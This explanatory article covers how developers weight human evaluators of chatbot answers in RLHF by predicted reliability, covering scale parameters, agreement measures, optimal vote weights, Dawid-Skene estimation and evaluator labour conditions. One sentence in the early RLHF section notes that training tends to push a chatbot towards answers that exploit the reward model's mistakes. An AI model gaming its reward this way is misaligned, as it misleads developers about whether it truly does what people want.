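# Weighting Human Evaluators by Predicted Reliability: Statistics and Fairness

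## How human judgements train AI systems and why some count for more

Weighting evaluators by predicted reliability means giving some people's judgements of AI outputs more weight because certain facts about those people suggest that they judge better. The evaluators, many of them contractors, compare and grade the answers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The facts may be their age or country, a law degree, or how fast they work. Whether such facts predict good judgement is a statistical question. Even if they do, it is still an open ethical question whether a developer may fairly give someone's judgements less weight because of them.

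Developers use human judgements to train AI systems mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that evaluators will probably prefer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect human preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, which scores new answers. Finally, they optimise the language model to earn high scores.

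RLHF became famous with ChatGPT, and in early 2023 it attracted most of the interest in refining language models after their initial training. It is now one of three main methods. Instruction tuning uses examples to teach a model the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains it on problems whose solutions a program can check. RLHF is used for qualities that are hard to specify, such as tone, style and the subtler human preferences.

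### From one click to a trained system

PRISM is a dataset of feedback on chatbot answers from about 1,500 people in 75 countries. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) take their running example from it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book. A participant asked whether the chatbot knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer.

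That preference becomes one row of data: the question, the preferred answer and the rejected one. The reward model that learns from it is usually a language model whose final layer, which predicts the next word, has been replaced with one that outputs a single number, the score. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the Ramaphosa answer's score relative to the Zuma answer's. The adjustment is large if the model had scored the Zuma answer higher, and tiny if it had already scored the Ramaphosa answer much higher. After training on many thousands of rows, the reward model can score answers that no evaluator has seen.

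Next, the chatbot answers a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot close to its starting behaviour, because training otherwise tends to push it towards answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. The evaluators take no part in this stage, so their earlier choices affect it only through the scores. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it relies on the same assumptions about how people choose.

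Developers also use human judgements to test a system for safety before and after release. In red-teaming, evaluators write provocative prompts to draw out biased, false or toxic answers. AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. One worker described two-hour red-teaming slots that were unpaid if the model did not fail in time.

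The same people may both produce a model's training data and evaluate the model. About 40 contractors did both for InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that preceded ChatGPT, including its main evaluations, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A blind spot shared by all 40 could have been trained into the model and then gone unnoticed in the evaluations. OpenAI also hired a separate group, which had supplied no training data, to check whether the model suited other people.

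### The choice formula and the scale parameter

To turn clicks into scores, a developer needs an assumption about how scores produce clicks. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answer A has score r_A and answer B has score r_B, the probability that an evaluator picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, which approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score leaves the probability unchanged.

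This formula applies one curve to everybody. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, point out that almost all deployed systems make this single-teacher assumption, even though the annotators and researchers behind three influential early systems disagreed in 23% to 37% of cases. The common remedy is to give each evaluator a scale parameter, β, which much of the literature calls "rationality":

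P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose A is better by 2 points. An evaluator with β = 1 picks A about 88% of the time, and one with β = 0.2 picks it about 60% of the time. An evaluator with β = 0 picks A half the time. Some versions of the model also allow negative values, for people who tend to pick the worse answer.

The parameter β acts as a weight when the developer uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from votes. Suppose the developer knows that one of two answers is 2 points better but has no idea which. A vote for A from an evaluator with β = 1 makes the odds about 7.4 to 1 that A is the better answer. The same vote from an evaluator with β = 0.2 makes them about 1.5 to 1. It would take five evaluators with β = 0.2, judging independently and all choosing A, to move the odds as far as the evaluator with β = 1 does alone.

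β and the scores appear in the formula only as a product, so doubling every β and halving every score leaves all the predictions unchanged, and the developer has to fix the scale of one of them by convention. The formula also assumes that everyone shares the same underlying scores and differs only in noise. Somebody who consistently and thoughtfully prefers another kind of answer will therefore get a low β, just like somebody who clicks at random. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge this and set differences in values aside as a separate problem.

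### Five points at which a developer can favour some evaluators

A developer can favour some evaluators when recruiting or excluding people, assigning tasks, or counting votes. The developer can also give their judgements more weight in the reward model's likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the choices people actually made.

OpenAI gave prospective InstructGPT contractors a screening test and kept those who did well. A separate group from the same suppliers took no test. These unscreened labellers agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened ones, so the test did not select for agreement. This does not prove that the test failed, because labellers can be reliable in other ways and can also agree on a wrong answer.

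Excluding an evaluator gives their judgements a weight of zero. Vendors that hire evaluators for AI developers often use software to flag workers who miss their targets, and in a survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 31% of workers reported a suspension, mostly without pay. Removing the weakest evaluators may not improve the data. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, reports that leaving out workers with poorer agreement did not help, even though agreement rates ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%.

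Routing means choosing whom to ask. Freedman and colleagues built an algorithm that decides at each step whether to consult an evaluator and, if so, whether an accurate but expensive one is worth the money. On a task of recommending academic papers, the versions that chose a specific evaluator did better than those that did not. Routing in commercial work can be much cruder, and companies can scale it back. Google used to encourage its raters to pass specialised material to someone with the right expertise. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate whatever parts they understood.

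When several people judge the same pair, the developer has to combine their votes. In the summarisation work, taking the most common answer of three equally weighted labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the weights were instead 3, 1 and 1, the first evaluator's vote would always decide the result. For questions that have a right answer, statistical theory gives a formula for the best weights.

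Favouring some evaluators over others is least visible when it is done in the likelihood. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) make the scale parameter a function of the evaluator's personal details and estimate it together with the reward. They fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, using gender, age, education, employment, marital status, English fluency, religion, location, ethnicity and experience with language models. Each characteristic adds to or subtracts from a person's scale parameter, relative to a baseline group. Being 55 to 64 years old adds 0.283, living in the United States 0.158, never having married 0.130, being male 0.053 and speaking fluent English only 0.009.

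A high coefficient shows that a group's choices follow the pooled reward closely, which could reflect care or simply tastes close to the pool's average. Liu, Lu and Sun interpret larger coefficients as higher rationality, but the data don't establish this, because nobody marked the comparisons as right or wrong, and the reward and the coefficients were estimated from the same choices. Their interpretation would also mean that being a bachelor matters fourteen times as much to rationality as fluency in the language of the answers, which would be odd.

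This was a research demonstration on a small model. If Freedman and colleagues are right that nearly all deployed systems treat their evaluators as one person, then explicit weights in the likelihood are still rare, and most of the favouring happens earlier, in the choice of who judges.

### Traits and track records

Developers can use three kinds of facts for this. Demographic traits include age, gender, religion and nationality. Credentials include degrees, professional licences and job histories. Behavioural traits are anything an employer can log about how someone works, such as time per task or number of tasks skipped. All three are cheap to collect, and demographic traits and credentials are available before a person has judged anything.

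A track record is the evaluator's own measured performance on gold questions, which have known answers and which the employer mixes into the ordinary work. The question about the South African president would make a good gold question because one of the two answers is false. Many other comparisons would not work because there is no answer key for which reply is better. Lambert gives the example of a user panicking about a presentation, where one reply bluntly says to practise and stop overthinking and the other is warm and sympathetic. No one can build up a track record on questions like this, so a developer who still wants to rank the evaluators has to rely on their traits or their agreement with others.

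Some vendors already keep track records. A worker at Telus, a large vendor, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company rated him weekly on quality-control tasks, and raters at another vendor, GlobalLogic, had to maintain 97% accuracy. Behavioural data, such as working speed, need more caution because employers partly create the behaviour they record. Of the workers surveyed, 69% had jobs with set times per task, and more than half of those said the times were often too short for accurate work. One worker described having five paid minutes to check a video that could last three hours. An evaluator who works quickly under such rules may be skilled or may only be trying to get paid.

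### Who does the evaluating

Over the past two years developers have put growing weight on credentials. In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, laid off at least 500 of the generalists who trained its chatbot Grok, as reported in Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*. It announced at the same time that its team of specialists in fields such as medicine and finance would grow tenfold, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025). By June 2026 the team included hundreds of experts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026).

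Some of the professionals who take this work have lost their previous jobs and are now teaching AI systems to do them, according to a magazine feature excerpted in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found too little public data to estimate even the size of the global workforce, so it is unknown how much of the evaluation professionals now do, although the shift towards them is clearer.

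Developers value credentials and pay much more for raters who have them. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes coders, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists earning up to $150 an hour, and sometimes more, through brokers such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier. Recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The median in the 2025 survey of American data workers was $15 an hour for a 29-hour week, or about $22,600 a year. The attorneys' hourly rate is about 27 times that median. The survey reached people through social media and worker networks, so it may over-represent unhappy workers, but the other reporting on ordinary raters gives similar wages.

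The people at the lower end were still working on leading products when reporters and researchers last looked closely. Fraizer (2025) reported in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* that GlobalLogic employed about 1,400 raters for Google in the spring of 2025. Generalists started at $16 an hour, while "super raters", who usually had a master's degree or a doctorate, got $20 or more for the same kind of work.

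Pay for credentialed experts also depends heavily on the platform. On 4 December 2026 the median advertised rate for experts in law, medicine and finance was $300 an hour at one platform and $24 at another, according to job-board data in AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*. A gap that wide makes pay a poor guide to how well anyone judges. A credential does not always determine what its holder judges, either. One biologist with a PhD, recruited as a subject expert, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that after a single specialised task the PhDs were doing the same work as everyone else.

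## Four things "reliable" can mean

A "reliable" evaluator may be accurate about facts, consistent with their own earlier judgements, in agreement with other evaluators, or faithful to the developer's instructions. The same person can do very well on one of these and badly on another, so somebody has to decide what judging well means before the developer can compare evaluators. A weight based on the wrong property can favour the wrong people.

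### Accuracy and consistency

Developers measure accuracy with gold questions. An evaluator who correctly names Cyril Ramaphosa as South Africa's president gets the question right even if everyone else in the pool picks Jacob Zuma. This evaluator would score high on accuracy and low on agreement.

Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, ranks accuracy as stronger evidence of reliability than agreement or consistency. But trusted answers are rare, and a developer who had them for every item wouldn't need evaluators, so gold questions cover only a sample of the work. Two researchers whom Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* warned that if that sample is unrepresentative, it will systematically miss problems. For example, questions about presidents and capitals won't show who can spot a bad clause in a contract.

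A developer can measure consistency without an answer key by showing the evaluator the same item again later and comparing the two judgements. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled the same texts before and after their main work. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, of which only 56 reported such a check.

An evaluator who always picks the left-hand answer is perfectly consistent but useless. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found a milder version of this problem in language models used in place of human judges. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 for consistency, where 1 is perfect, but favoured answers in a particular position. The judges saw every pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have picked each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B picked its favoured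 position about 69% of the time.

Showing the same pair again in the opposite order exposes this habit. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did this with human evaluators, who rated pairs of responses on a five-point scale. Their ratings moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. The correlation between different evaluators' ratings was 0.688 for form but only 0.445 for meaning. Rating shifts and correlations are not directly comparable, but these results suggest that people with fairly stable opinions about meaning still differed from one another.

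### Agreement

The simplest agreement score is the percentage of items on which two evaluators give the same answer. It can be flattering. Suppose two evaluators each flag 10 of 100 chatbot answers as harmful and have only three of those in common. They also agree on 83 harmless answers, so their agreement is 86%. Two people flagging 10 answers each at random would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

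κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the evaluators gave the same answer, and p_e is the share on which random flagging at the same rates would have produced a match. The two evaluators score (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The correction can also be large in practice. On a standard set of chatbot comparisons, Norman and colleagues found that AI judges whose raw agreement with human experts was about 85% had a kappa of about 0.48. The 85% figure excludes ties, though, which may explain part of the drop.

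Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) object in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* that kappa penalises people for agreeing about how common a category is. The example supports their objection. If one evaluator had flagged 4 answers and the other 16, still with 3 in common, they would again have agreed on 86 answers, but kappa would have risen to 0.25.

They recommend Krippendorff's own measure, alpha, which works with any number of evaluators, even when some judgements are missing, and can treat a near miss as less serious than a total disagreement. In their example, five people rated 40 news articles on a four-point scale for how competitive a political candidate seemed. Alpha was 0.48 when every mismatch counted the same and 0.76 when near misses counted for less, so the choice of formula alone can make the same people look mediocre or fairly good.

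None of these scores measures accuracy. Three evaluators who all think Zuma is still president agree perfectly. Evaluators can also agree when the rating scale is faulty. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) found this when nine language models rated social media comments for hatefulness. On a question about violence, the models had an alpha of 0.758, but the steps of the five-point scale were out of order, meaning that a higher rating did not reliably require a more hateful comment.

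Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. Harvey and colleagues list five sources of trouble in labelled data:

- The evaluator didn't follow the instructions.
- The instructions were ambiguous.
- The material didn't contain enough information to settle the question.
- The answer depended on personal values or beliefs.
- The evaluator was the wrong kind of judge for the task, such as an AI answering a question about human preferences.

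They suggest removing only evaluators who ignored the instructions or were the wrong kind of judge. In a study they cite, however, managers rejected many people's work and refused to pay them over disagreements that probably came from unclear or impossible tasks. Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all hold.

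### Conformity to the developer

Conformity means judging as the developer wants. Developers measure it by comparing an evaluator's labels with their own. When OpenAI's researchers chose labellers for InstructGPT, they treated 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off, as Coyne (2026) notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. The researchers were open about aligning the model to their own preferences.

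A conformity test and a set of gold questions both have an answer key, but they differ in what happens when a careful evaluator disputes it. Someone can look up who is president and may find that the key is wrong, but if the dispute is about whether an answer is too chatty, the developer's label stands because the developer set it. An evaluator who follows outdated guidelines that still name Zuma as president gets a perfect conformity score despite being wrong about the fact.

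### What the evaluators are there to do

Which property matters depends on why the developer is asking. Coyne describes three roles that evaluators can play. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases that the designers have no time to decide. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave. The roles lead to different ways of running the work:

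| Role | Whom to select | How to check their work | How to combine judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People likely to judge as the designers would | Designers' labels, agreement scores | A single yes or no is usually enough |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise | Agreement scores | A single yes or no is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Neither agreement scores nor designers' labels | Keep the percentage on each side |
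| Authority as representatives | A random, representative group | Neither agreement scores nor designers' labels | A moral question, with majority rule as the usual starting point |

InstructGPT is Coyne's main example of extension. Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant is closer to evidence, because the company mostly let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter the workers by agreement.

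Evidence gives a developer a reason to believe something, so a developer with better evidence may overrule it. Authority gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer still thinks the evaluators chose badly. According to Coyne, evaluators gain authority only if they are a random or representative group and the developer has, at least implicitly, consented to be bound by them. Lawyers recruited by a broker for their degrees are not a representative group, so their judgments may be excellent evidence about contracts but have no authority of this kind.

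Agreement scores are the wrong measure of reliability when evaluators represent a population, because members of a representative sample will disagree if the population is divided. Suppose 60% of the public thinks a certain joke is acceptable and 40% does not, and a panel of 100 evaluators matches this split. Two panellists picked at random will agree about 52% of the time. If the developer removes 20 of the people who object to the joke, agreement rises to about 63%, but the panel now overstates public acceptance as 75% instead of 60%.

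Consistency checks don't have this problem. An evaluator who gives opposite answers to the same question a week apart may have no settled view to represent, whichever side they are on. Harvey and colleagues suggest that on subjective tasks these checks may identify good work better than agreement between evaluators does.

Mixing the roles also causes problems. A panel cannot represent the public independently if the developer removes members for disagreeing with the company. Coyne warns that a company could then present its own choices as the public's and seem less responsible for any harm. Vague instructions also mix the roles, though less obviously. OpenAI told its labellers to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which does not specify whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own view. Coyne thinks such instructions may partly explain why agreement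 is so often low.

The proposed remedy is to ask about each quality separately, with different evaluators and checks for each. This would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how to weigh politeness against accuracy when combining the results into one reward. Coyne answers that designers, evidence or representatives could settle that too, but this only moves the problem from judging each quality to weighing them against each other.

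### When two groups read the question differently

Sometimes evaluators disagree because they interpret the instructions differently. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that "helpful" may mean informative to one evaluator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. In the earlier example of the user panicking about a presentation, evaluators who want usable advice will prefer the blunt reply, and those who want support will prefer the warm one. If each evaluator applies the same reading every time, both groups will pass a consistency check. Neither group has made an error, because the instructions didn't specify which reading to use.

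This is called measurement non-invariance, meaning that the same question measures different things in different groups. The less common reading will tend to get a low scale parameter, as any minority taste does. The developer should rewrite the question if the groups only read the word differently, but may need to preserve both views if they want different things from a chatbot.

Statisticians look for the problem with tests for differential item functioning, which they also use on exams. Suppose that native speakers do better than non-native speakers on a wordy mathematics question. They may know more mathematics, or the wording may be getting in the way. The test therefore compares people with the same mathematical ability. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, write the model as

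log-odds of a correct answer = (a + γ)θ + d + δ

Here θ is the person's ability, d reflects how easy the question is, and a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak candidates. For the reference group, γ and δ are zero. If δ differs from zero for the other group, the question is easier or harder for its members than for equally able people in the reference group. If γ differs from zero, the gap varies with ability. An older method, Mantel-Haenszel, sorts people into bands by total score, compares the groups' odds of a correct answer within each band, and pools the results.

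When comparing evaluators, we need to hold fixed the material they judge. In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) used 50,000 social media comments that about 10,000 people had rated on ten aspects of hate speech. Their model estimated how hateful each comment was and how readily each person gave high ratings. They then compared how 4,276 people rated comments targeting Black people and comments targeting white people. For comments with the same estimated hatefulness, the typical Black evaluator's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring ratings were 1.42 times as high when the target was Black. For the typical white evaluator, the odds were 0.97 times as high.

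Alpha was similar within both groups and across the whole pool, so agreement scores did not reveal this difference. The groups also overlapped a great deal, and most individuals showed no statistically significant leaning either way. The test also does not show why the groups differed. Black evaluators may have read the questions differently or noticed insults that others missed.

Groups can also differ in how much their answers scatter. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) compared hate-speech labellers older and younger than 33. A model that gave both groups the same baselines and the same links between questions and underlying attitudes fitted the data, but it stopped fitting when the researchers also required equal error variance. A scale parameter can represent this difference in scatter, but not a difference in what groups mean by "helpful".

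These tests need some questions that work the same way in both groups, called anchors, and a bad anchor can reverse the result. In an example from Wallin and Huang, three of five questions work the same way in two groups, and the other two favour one group by 0.6 and 0.8. If the analyst wrongly uses the question with the 0.8 advantage as the anchor, it appears neutral, the three sound questions appear to disadvantage that group by 0.8, and the group's average ability appears 0.8 higher. Both interpretations fit the data equally well, so the analyst needs outside knowledge, or an assumption such as "most questions are fine", to choose between them. A correctly flagged question is not necessarily unfair, so someone still has to read it and work out why the groups differ.

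### A dose, a slur and an answer about abortion

Suppose a chatbot states the maximum daily dose of a drug. Whether the dose is right is a matter of fact, so the developer should want accuracy and can sensibly test evaluators with gold questions about other drugs. A pharmacist's ratings should not get less weight because nine laypeople disagree. Whether the chatbot should also tell the user to see a doctor is partly a matter of company policy, so the developer may reasonably want conformity to that policy, and the pharmacist has less of an advantage.

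Suppose the chatbot has to judge a message in which members of a minority use a slur among themselves as a term of affection. For Coyne, offensiveness depends on community standards, so evaluators give evidence about what a community thinks, and the developer has to say which community. An outsider who flags the word every time is consistent and may agree with most of the pool, but may still be wrong about how the people in the conversation take it. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, in *Annotators with Attitudes*, stress that how toxic a text seems can depend on the reader's identity and beliefs. One way to act on this is to ask the relevant groups separately. Kivlichan (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, describes a Google study that gave the same comments to African American raters, LGBTQ raters and raters who were neither. Members of a community can also disagree about a slur, so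 the developer should keep the percentage who gave each answer.

An answer about abortion usually contains several kinds of claim. The legal time limit in a given country is a matter of fact, which a lawyer may be more likely to know. Whether abortion is wrong and whether a chatbot should take a side are contested questions, on which careful, informed people disagree because their values differ. These questions have no answer key, so a high agreement score might only show that the developer hired like-minded people. According to Coyne, the developer can decide such questions itself and take responsibility, or hand them to a representative panel, whose members' claim to an equal say would rest on political arguments rather than test scores.

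The pharmacist may deserve extra weight on the dose, but not on the slur or the morality of abortion. A single reliability weight for all three would be wrong for at least one of them, however carefully the developer estimated it. Before computing any weight, the developer has to decide what the evaluator should be reliable at, and no formula can settle that.

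## The best weights when a question has a right answer

Suppose a question has a right answer and a developer knows how often each evaluator is right. There is then a best way to combine their votes. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a dose in a chatbot's answer is safe, let p be the probability that an evaluator answers correctly. Each vote gets the weight

w = log(p / (1 − p))

and the developer adds up the weights on each side and chooses the heavier one. Nitzan and Paroush published this result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). It is also the last of the theorems that Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983) collected in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*.

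### Where the formula comes from

This derivation assumes that yes and no are equally likely before anyone votes, and that evaluators make mistakes independently. If an evaluator who is right 90% of the time votes yes, that vote is nine times as probable when the true answer is yes as when it is no, so it multiplies the odds of yes by 9. In general, a yes vote from an evaluator who is right with probability p multiplies the odds by p/(1 − p), and a no vote divides them by the same number. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so if each vote has weight log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of yes are the total weight of the yes votes minus the total weight of the no votes. The side with more total weight is therefore the more probable answer, and no rule can be right more often than one that always picks the more probable answer.

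With natural logarithms, an accuracy of 60% gives a weight of 0.41, 90% gives 2.20 and 99% gives 4.60. It takes six agreeing evaluators with 60% accuracy to outweigh one with 90%. Somebody who guesses at random gets a weight of zero. Somebody who is wrong 90% of the time gets −2.20, because reversing that person's votes is as informative as following the votes of someone who is right 90% of the time. If yes is more likely before anyone votes, the developer adds the log of those starting odds to the yes side and doesn't change the weights.

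The same rule applies to the choice formula with scale parameter β. Under that formula, the log-odds that an evaluator picks the better answer equal β times the difference in scores, so this product is the weight of the evaluator's vote.

An evaluator's weight depends only on their own accuracy, but their influence also depends on who else is voting. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the example of three people with accuracies of 70%, 60% and 55%. The first person's weight exceeds the combined weight of the other two, so that person should decide alone. If the third person's accuracy rises to 65%, the best rule becomes a simple majority, even though the first person's accuracy and weight haven't changed.

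### The cost of a wrong weight

Three evaluators with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60% get weights of 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the first always decides and the result is right 90% of the time. A simple majority is right only 79.2% of the time, because the two weaker evaluators are sometimes both wrong and outvote the first.

Suppose the developer was mistaken and the first evaluator's true accuracy is also 60%. The weighted rule still lets that evaluator decide, so it is right 60% of the time, whereas a simple majority would be right 64.8%.

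| True accuracy of the favoured evaluator | Weighted rule | Simple majority |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 79.2% |
| 80% | 80% | 74.4% |
| 70% | 70% | 69.6% |
| 60% | 60% | 64.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 60.0% |

The two rules are equally accurate when this evaluator is right about 69% of the time, so the developer could overestimate the evaluator's accuracy by 20 percentage points without making the results less accurate. If the overestimate is larger, the weights reduce accuracy because they stop the other two evaluators from correcting the first one's mistakes. The developer would not notice this from the votes alone, since the result always matches the vote of the evaluator the developer trusts.

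The size of these errors depends on whether p comes from the evaluator's own track record or, more riskily, from the average of a group they belong to. Even track records are noisy. If someone gets 80 of 100 gold questions right, the 95% confidence interval for their true accuracy is about 72% to 88%. The corresponding weights run from 0.94 to 1.99, so one evaluator could deserve about twice the weight of another with the same test score.

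Shorter tests give less reliable estimates of accuracy. About one in nine evaluators with a true accuracy of 80% will get ten gold questions out of ten right. Their estimated accuracy is then 100%, so the formula gives them infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich (2013) discuss this problem in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* and point out that when a developer has to estimate accuracies from test results, no single rule is best for every set of true accuracies.

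One remedy is a weight that grows more slowly with accuracy. Li and Liu (2015), in *Cheaper and Better*, prefer a linear weight, which for two possible answers is 2p − 1. Raising accuracy from 90% to 99% doubles the log-odds weight but increases the linear one by only about a fifth. In some of their experiments, which estimated each worker's accuracy from ten gold questions, the linear weights gave better results. Li and Liu also penalise uncertain estimates when choosing whom to hire. On a task of distinguishing two bird species, their method selected fewer than 10 of 39 workers and did better than a standard method that used many more.

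### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Gold questions are expensive, and most evaluators answer few of them. Dawid and Skene (1979) showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* how to estimate people's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. In the medical problem they addressed, several doctors had taken the same patients' histories, and the records differed.

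The method, expectation-maximisation, alternates between two steps. It usually starts by treating the majority's answers as correct and estimating everyone's accuracy against them. In the expectation step, the developer uses these accuracies to calculate the probability that each answer to each question is right. In the maximisation step, the developer recalculates everyone's accuracy from those probabilities, so that a vote for an answer with a 70% chance of being right counts as 0.7 of a correct answer. The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

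Suppose the three evaluators from the last example answer 100 yes-or-no questions. On average, all three will agree on 34. The first will disagree with both of the others on 18, and the second and third will each do so on 24. The developer sees only these counts.

Scored against the majority, the evaluators appear 82%, 76% and 76% accurate. This overstates the accuracy of the weaker two, because each evaluator's own vote counts toward the majority. At these accuracies, the first evaluator has a 31% chance of being right when the other two both disagree with them. Each round of recalculation raises that chance, which passes 50% in the sixth round and settles at 80%, with estimated accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%. The first evaluator's answer is then chosen in all 18 of these cases.

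The information comes from which evaluators agree with each other. On average, the second and third agree on 52 of 100 questions, about as often as if they had flipped coins, but each agrees with the first on 58. The simplest explanation is that the first evaluator knows the answers and the others mostly don't. The counts in a real batch would vary around these averages, and the differences are so small that the estimates could be far off. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure", though it can stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

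The full model gives each evaluator a confusion matrix instead of a single accuracy. This is a table of how often the person gives each answer for each possible truth, and it separates people who miss harmful content from people who flag everything. Passonneau and Carpenter work through a case in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), which translates easily to chatbot answers. Suppose 20% of answers are harmful and three evaluators judge one of them:

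| Evaluator | Chance of saying "harmful" if it is harmful | Chance of saying "harmful" if it is harmless | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 40% | Harmful |
| Second | 65% | 30% | Harmful |
| Third | 90% | 20% | Harmless |

The probability that the answer is harmful and receives these three votes is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1, or 0.00975. The probability that it is harmless and receives the same votes is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.0768. Given the votes, the probability that the answer is harmless is therefore 89%, even though two of the three evaluators flagged it. The first two raise many false alarms, and the third rarely misses a harmful answer.

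Someone who says "harmful" 90% of the time regardless of the content has no effect on the result, because both products change by the same factor. A biased evaluator can still be useful if their answers depend on the content. If such a person flags nearly everything, their rare "harmless" is strong evidence.

### Reliability weights in preference training

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply this method to current preference training in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They used two public datasets in which several people had compared the same pairs of answers for helpfulness. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons from 227 evaluators, some of them domain experts. The other, part of HelpSteer2, has 11,824 comparisons but does not identify its evaluators, so the researchers treated all ratings in the same list position as one person's. This gave them six "evaluators",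 each of which may combine ratings from several people.

Each evaluator gets a three-by-three confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each verdict (A is better, B is better or a tie) for each possible true preference. Expectation-maximisation estimates the matrices together with the most probable true preference for each comparison. Training uses these estimated preferences and drops the ties. An evaluator's reliability score, q, is the average of the three probabilities of a correct verdict.

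A second stage decides how strongly each comparison should affect training. Among the evaluators who chose a side, each gets a normalised weight:

weight = q / (sum of q for everyone who chose a side)

Adding up the weights behind each answer gives two shares, P_A and P_B. These determine a consistency score, s, which is 1 if everyone chose the same answer and 0 if the shares are equal:

s = 1 + P_A log₂ P_A + P_B log₂ P_B

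Finally, the developer multiplies the comparison's training loss, which measures how badly the model's preferences fit the data, by

½ (tanh(s/λ) + 1)

The constant λ controls how sharply the multiplier rises with agreement. With the default λ = 1, the multiplier runs from 0.50 for an even split to 0.88 for a unanimous vote, so an evenly split comparison counts more than half as much as a unanimous one.

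The normalised weights are much flatter than log-odds weights. If an evaluator with a score of 0.9 disagrees with two evaluators who each score 0.6, the first holds only 43% of the weight. The second stage treats this as a nearly even split and sets the multiplier at 0.51. On a yes-or-no question with those accuracies, the log-odds rule would give the first evaluator's answer an 80% chance of being right. Someone who guesses among the three options also keeps a positive score of about one third.

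Huang and colleagues tested the method on two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They compared it with direct preference optimisation and two variants, SimPO and IPO, trained on labels that gave every evaluator an equal vote. They measured how often the trained model's answers beat those of older GPT-4 models on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where a language model is the judge.

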